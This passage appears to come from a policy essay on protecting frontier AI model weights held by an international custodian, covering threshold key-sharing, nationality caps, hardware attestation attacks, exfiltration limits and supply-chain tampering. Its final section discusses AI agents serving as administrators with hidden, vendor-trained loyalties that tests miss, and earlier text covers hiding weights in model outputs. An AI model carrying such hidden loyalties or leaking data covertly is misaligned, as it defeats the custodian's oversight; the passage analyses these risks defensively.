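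The scheme has two practical weaknesses. Any machine that creates or reassembles the key briefly holds all of it. Former officers who kept copies of their shares could together restore an old key, so when officers leave, the custodian should re-encrypt the weights under a new key and destroy the old encrypted copies.

### Nine officers, five shares

Suppose that each of nine officers has an independent 10 per cent chance of being disloyal, and that any five can restore the key. There are 126 ways to choose five officers from nine. The chance that a particular five are disloyal and the other four loyal is 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.00066 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 0.083 per cent chance that exactly five are disloyal, and including the cases with six or more raises the chance of theft to 0.089 per cent. If one officer held the whole key, the chance would be 10 per cent, more than a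 hundred times as high.

In general, if *k* of *n* officers are needed and each is disloyal with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* are disloyal is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* officers from *n*.

Disloyal officers can also refuse to take part in a release when the agreed conditions for it are met. Blocking the release takes five refusals if five of the nine officers must act, but only three if seven must act.

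| Officers needed | Chance of theft | Refusals that block a release | Chance of a blocked release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.089% | 5 | 0.089% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.0064% | 4 | 0.83% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 3 | 5.3% |

Raising the threshold from five to seven makes theft about 300 times less likely and a blocked release about 60 times more likely. A custodian might accept that, because it can replace officers who refuse but cannot recover stolen weights. But replacing them takes time, and members would need the weights most urgently just after a supplier cut them off. Illness and closed borders can also keep loyal officers away, as ICANN found in 2020.

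The 10 per cent figure is invented, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the chance of disloyalty is 20 per cent, the chance of theft with a threshold of five rises to about 2 per cent, only ten times lower than with a single keeper. The calculation also assumes that any five disloyal officers would pool their shares, which overstates the risk because agents of rival states would usually not want to help one another.

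### Officers whose governments act together

The assumption that officers act independently of one another is the most likely to fail. Suppose five of the nine officers come from allied states, there is a 10 per cent chance that those governments decide together to take the weights, and all five officers obey. The chance of theft is then 10 per cent, the same as with one keeper. Even if each officer had a 20 per cent chance of refusing, all five would obey about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The chance of theft would then be 3.3 per cent, 37 times the chance with independent officers.

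A rule for nationality caps follows from this. Let *g* be the number of officers from a group of states that might act together. They cannot open the vault by themselves if *g* is at most *k* − 1. The remaining officers can open it without them if *n* − *g* is at least *k*, so *g* must also be at most *n* − *k*. The cap is the smaller of the two limits:

*g* ≤ min(*k* − 1, *n* − *k*)

With nine officers, the cap is four if five must act, three if six must act and two if seven must act. These caps leave no margin for an officer outside the group who is bribed or ill. To allow for *m* such officers, the custodian subtracts *m* from the cap. If five must act and the margin is two, no group can have more than two officers.

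Strict caps work only if there are enough independent groups. Nine posts and a cap of two require at least five groups, and it may be hard to name five groups of technically capable states that would never combine against the rest. With only three groups of three officers each, a threshold of seven would give every group a veto, as Khrushchev's three-headed secretariat would have done. A threshold of five or six would let any two groups overrule the third.

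Under Forethought's plan, nine founding members hold parts of the weights and six must agree to decrypt them. The five members that belong to the Five Eyes could not decrypt the model alone, but together they could block the other four. The rule above would allow them, as a group, only three of the nine parts. Forethought also gives the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the United States tries to seize control. It is sensible to make stopping a model easier than decrypting it, since stopping it by mistake does less lasting harm than releasing it by mistake. However, a single member could use the switch to put pressure on the others.

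The cap should count where officers live as well as their nationality, because a government can arrest a foreign resident or stop him at the airport. It seems safer for officers to keep their shares in their home countries than at the vault, where the host state can seize them all together. A government can still demand its own nationals' shares, but the cap already allows for that loss. Keeping the shares abroad would, however, make releases slower.

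### When the model has to run

A threshold scheme protects weights in storage. The root key can stay inside its module for years, because the module only has to sign a small amount of data every few months. But running a large model requires loading its decrypted weights into the memory of many chips at once, and whoever controls those chips may be able to copy the weights without any share of the decryption key. If the custodian gives copies to its members instead of running the model for them, the same danger moves to the members' data centres.

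Confidential computing offers partial protection. The processor encrypts the data in its memory and signs a statement, called an attestation, about which program it is running. The officers could set the system to release the key only to chips running an approved program, so that an administrator would see only encrypted memory. RAND recommended the technique in its 2024 study of protecting weights, which listed 38 ways to attack them.

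In October 2025 a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that exposed the limits of this protection. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they connected a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestations. An attacker with such keys can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the researchers showed that this also undermined the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against people who can physically tamper with a server. A custodian's own technicians could do this, so the custodian would need two-person teams of different nationalities in the machine room as well as at the vault.

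Attestations also rely on the chip's manufacturer, which holds the master keys used to certify its products. All three of these companies are American. A government that could compel one of them to certify a fake chip would not need help from anyone on the custodian's staff.

Limits on outgoing data work even if a thief controls the machines. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had restricted how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, and that access to the weights needed approval from two people. If a custodian serves 1,000 people at once and sends each of them 400 bytes of text per second, the traffic comes to about 35 gigabytes a day. A thief who used all of it would need 81 days to send out a 2.8-terabyte model, compared with about six hours over an unrestricted gigabit connection. If he could use only 1 per cent of it unnoticed, he would need 22 years.

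A staff member could hide the weights in the model's answers, for instance by choosing between two equally good words. Roy Rinberg and colleagues proposed a defence in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). A separate machine repeats the calculation behind an answer and checks that the model would have produced those words. In one test this cut the amount of data that could be hidden to less than half a per cent. The checking machine needs its own trustworthy operators, and the custodian would still have to search people at the door in case someone carried out a drive in a bag.

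Tamper-evident logs make it harder for an administrator to hide what he did. Each entry includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it, so changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint. If the custodian sends the latest fingerprint to all members every hour, nobody can change earlier entries without the members being able to detect it. But the log cannot guarantee that entries were true or complete to begin with, and an administrator may still be able to stop the system from recording an action at all.

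### Who builds the machines

According to Gellman, American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations so that Washington would not have to depend on UNSCOM's cooperation. A state with a lawful right to use a custodian's models might want its own secret access for the same reason.

Buying equipment from a neutral country is not enough. For decades governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company since 1970 and had weakened its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages.

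The custodian could buy standard products through intermediaries, so that the maker would not know which units were going to the vault. It could then choose some at random for engineers from rival states to take apart. Suppose a supplier has tampered with 5 of 100 network cards and the engineers inspect 10. They have a 42 per cent chance of picking at least one bad card, which they must then recognise as bad. If the supplier has tampered with only one card, the chance falls to 10 per cent, and one card may be enough for a spy. The custodian should therefore X-ray and test every unit, and use dismantling mainly as a deterrent.

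This crossed inspection creates risks that ABACC faces less. A Chinese engineer who found a flaw in an American chip might tell Beijing but not colleagues. Two inspectors from rival states should therefore examine each device together and record what they find before either leaves. The American government might also forbid Chinese engineers to open its most advanced chips, and it would then be asking China to trust equipment it could not inspect.

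After inspection, the custodian must make sure nobody swaps the device. ICANN's practice is a good guide. Its staff keep sensitive media in sealed, numbered bags that show whether they have been opened. It published the script and camera footage of an acceptance test for a security module in November 2026. It also destroyed two old modules at a ceremony in August and published a certificate, as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records.

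Even an honest supplier can disrupt a custodian's work by discontinuing a product. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that ICANN had to abandon a root key it had created in 2023 because the maker of its security modules was ending support for them. ICANN switched to another vendor and created a new key in 2024. A custodian with two suppliers from different countries could switch more easily, though it would struggle to find a second supplier of the most advanced AI chips.

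### Security software and AI agents

Security software needs almost unlimited access to the computer it protects, and its maker updates it often. In 2017 the Russian company Kaspersky acknowledged that its antivirus program had copied secret American hacking tools from a home computer in 2014. Kaspersky said the program had flagged the files as suspicious and that the company had deleted its copies. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024. China would see much the same risk in a custodian whose monitoring programs all came from American firms.

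The custodian could keep such programs off the machines that hold decrypted weights, or run them there without an outside connection. Engineers from several countries would inspect each update, and the custodian would send members the update's fingerprint before installing it. These checks would delay urgent repairs, giving attackers longer to exploit a newly discovered flaw.

AI agents, which can carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, make the problem harder. A custodian might use them to read logs, look for flaws or manage servers, because no human team could keep up with the volume of work. An agent that manages servers has an administrator's powers. It has no nationality, but the company that trained it does, and might have built in a hidden loyalty that tests would miss. The company's home state could also force it to withdraw the agent, as the American order of June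 2026 showed.

The threshold calculation applies to AI agents too. A deceptive instruction that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, so nine copies should not count as nine independent officers. The custodian should count all agents from one company as a single member of that company's national group, and give none of them a share of the key. It could have agents from rival states' companies check each other's work, with a person approving any action that involves the weights. These agents may still share weaknesses, because their makers often train them on similar text with similar methods.
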